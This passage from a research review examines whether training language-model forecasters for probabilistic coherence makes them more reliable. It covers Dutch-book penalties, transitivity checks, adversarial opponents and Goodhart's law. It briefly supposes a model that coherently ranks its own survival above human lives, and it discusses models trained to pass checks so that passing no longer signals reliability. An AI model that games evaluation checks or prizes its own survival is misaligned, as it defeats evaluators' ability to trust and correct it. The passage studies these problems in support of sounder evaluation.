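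The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, became competitive with much larger models on events from May to August 2025. Its long-term forecasts also became much more coherent on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the training rewarded only accuracy and calibration. Each training question asked for one answer and its probability, so the model was not directly trained to make related forecasts agree.

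This supports the idea that a better forecaster tends to be more coherent, but not that making a forecaster more coherent improves it. Some changes to a model affect coherence and reliability separately. When Matta and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to think step by step, its calibration error fell by 22% and its violations of the rule for combined events fell by 41%, but its confidence stayed as sensitive to rewording. They also found that a version of Llama 3.1 70B with further training on human feedback was slightly better calibrated than the original but 15% worse on the rule for combined events, and its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

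### Does broad coherence require a better model of the world?

A model can pass one coherence check with a simple trick, but Paleka and colleagues expect it to be difficult to satisfy a wide variety of checks "without a consistent world model". If an evaluator asks about thousands of related events in separate sessions, the model can't adjust each answer to fit the others. The easiest way to stay coherent may then be to base every answer on the same picture of how events could unfold.

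Dragonevskiy's tests before training offer some support. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, which it probably knew well. When it compared the heights of mountains, the median sure profit was 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5. But for the three-billion-parameter version, the median was zero on both subjects. That model was nearly certain of almost everything, so its coherence probably doesn't mean that it knew more about mountains.

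A consistent picture of the world can also be false. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a coherent flat-earther, whom no bettor could exploit using logic alone. So broad coherence may require a detailed model of a world, but not an accurate model of ours.

Coherent goals can still be harmful. Andrews, who proposes training models with penalties for incoherence, describes coherence as "in important respects value-neutral" and no substitute for other ways of evaluating or rewarding a model. The axioms of rational choice rule out circular preferences, but a model that always ranks its own survival above human lives can satisfy them. Making a model's preferences more coherent could therefore make its behaviour more predictable without making it safer.

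Better prediction of text doesn't guarantee coherence either. Dragonevskiy proves this with two imaginary authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Suppose the first wrote 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim an 80% chance in a formal context and 20% in an informal one. These are correct predictions of what the author will write, but a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

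More text from the same authors would not remove this contradiction, because ordinary training never compares the two answers. A penalty for inconsistency would remove it, and users would get the same answer in either style. But an answer of 80%, 50% or 20% in both contexts would satisfy the penalty equally well, so something else has to determine which answer is right.

### Do checks still reveal errors after training?

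Once a developer trains a model to pass a check, passing may no longer be good evidence that the model is reliable. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could be "Goodharted" in this way, a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people start optimising it. ArbitrageForecaster showed the problem even without training, when it did better on the targeted checks but did not reliably forecast better.

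Dragonevskiy's first training experiment comes closest to testing this. After training with the Dutch-book penalty alone, all four models rarely contradicted themselves on negation, yet their accuracy on chain questions ranged from chance to 97.5%. The most accurate model had a median profit of 0.006 on negation, compared with an average of 0.003 for all four. An evaluator who ranked the models by their profit on negation would therefore have placed the most accurate one below at least one of the others.

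The transitivity check, which was not part of the training, gave a better indication. The successful model's profit was about an eighth of the average for models trained only on facts, at the bottom of the range for the four runs. This suggests that a check can remain useful if developers keep it out of training, but four runs are too few to establish that.

Coherence can also spread to checks outside the training. In the later experiment, transitivity improved in all ten runs even though the penalty did not cover it. In the first experiment, compliance with the rule for combined events, which was also outside the training, did not improve beyond chance. Rewording a check may not make it independent of the training. When Dragonevskiy tested Phi-3.5 with a new Russian phrase for "it is not the case that", the profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the model without the penalty. If coherence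 spreads this easily while accuracy stays the same, even a new version of a check could give false reassurance.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether the contradictions that remain after such training still point to wrong answers. The experiments measure how far coherence spreads and, in some cases, the model's overall accuracy. Researchers could test this by training a model on half of the rules and measuring, before and after training, how strongly violations of each rule correlate with errors. If the correlation weakened only for the trained rules, evaluators could still use violations of the others to find errors. If it weakened for all of the rules, evaluators would need outcomes or other outside evidence.

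Paleka and colleagues suggest training against an opponent that keeps looking for questions the model will answer inconsistently. Dragonevskiy tested a simple version of this opponent, a small network that divided its stake between real and fake opportunities for profit without knowing which were which. It learned to place 75% of its stake on the real ones, up from about 50%. But a model can adapt to this opponent too, so Dragonevskiy recommends a separate, fixed procedure for the final audit.
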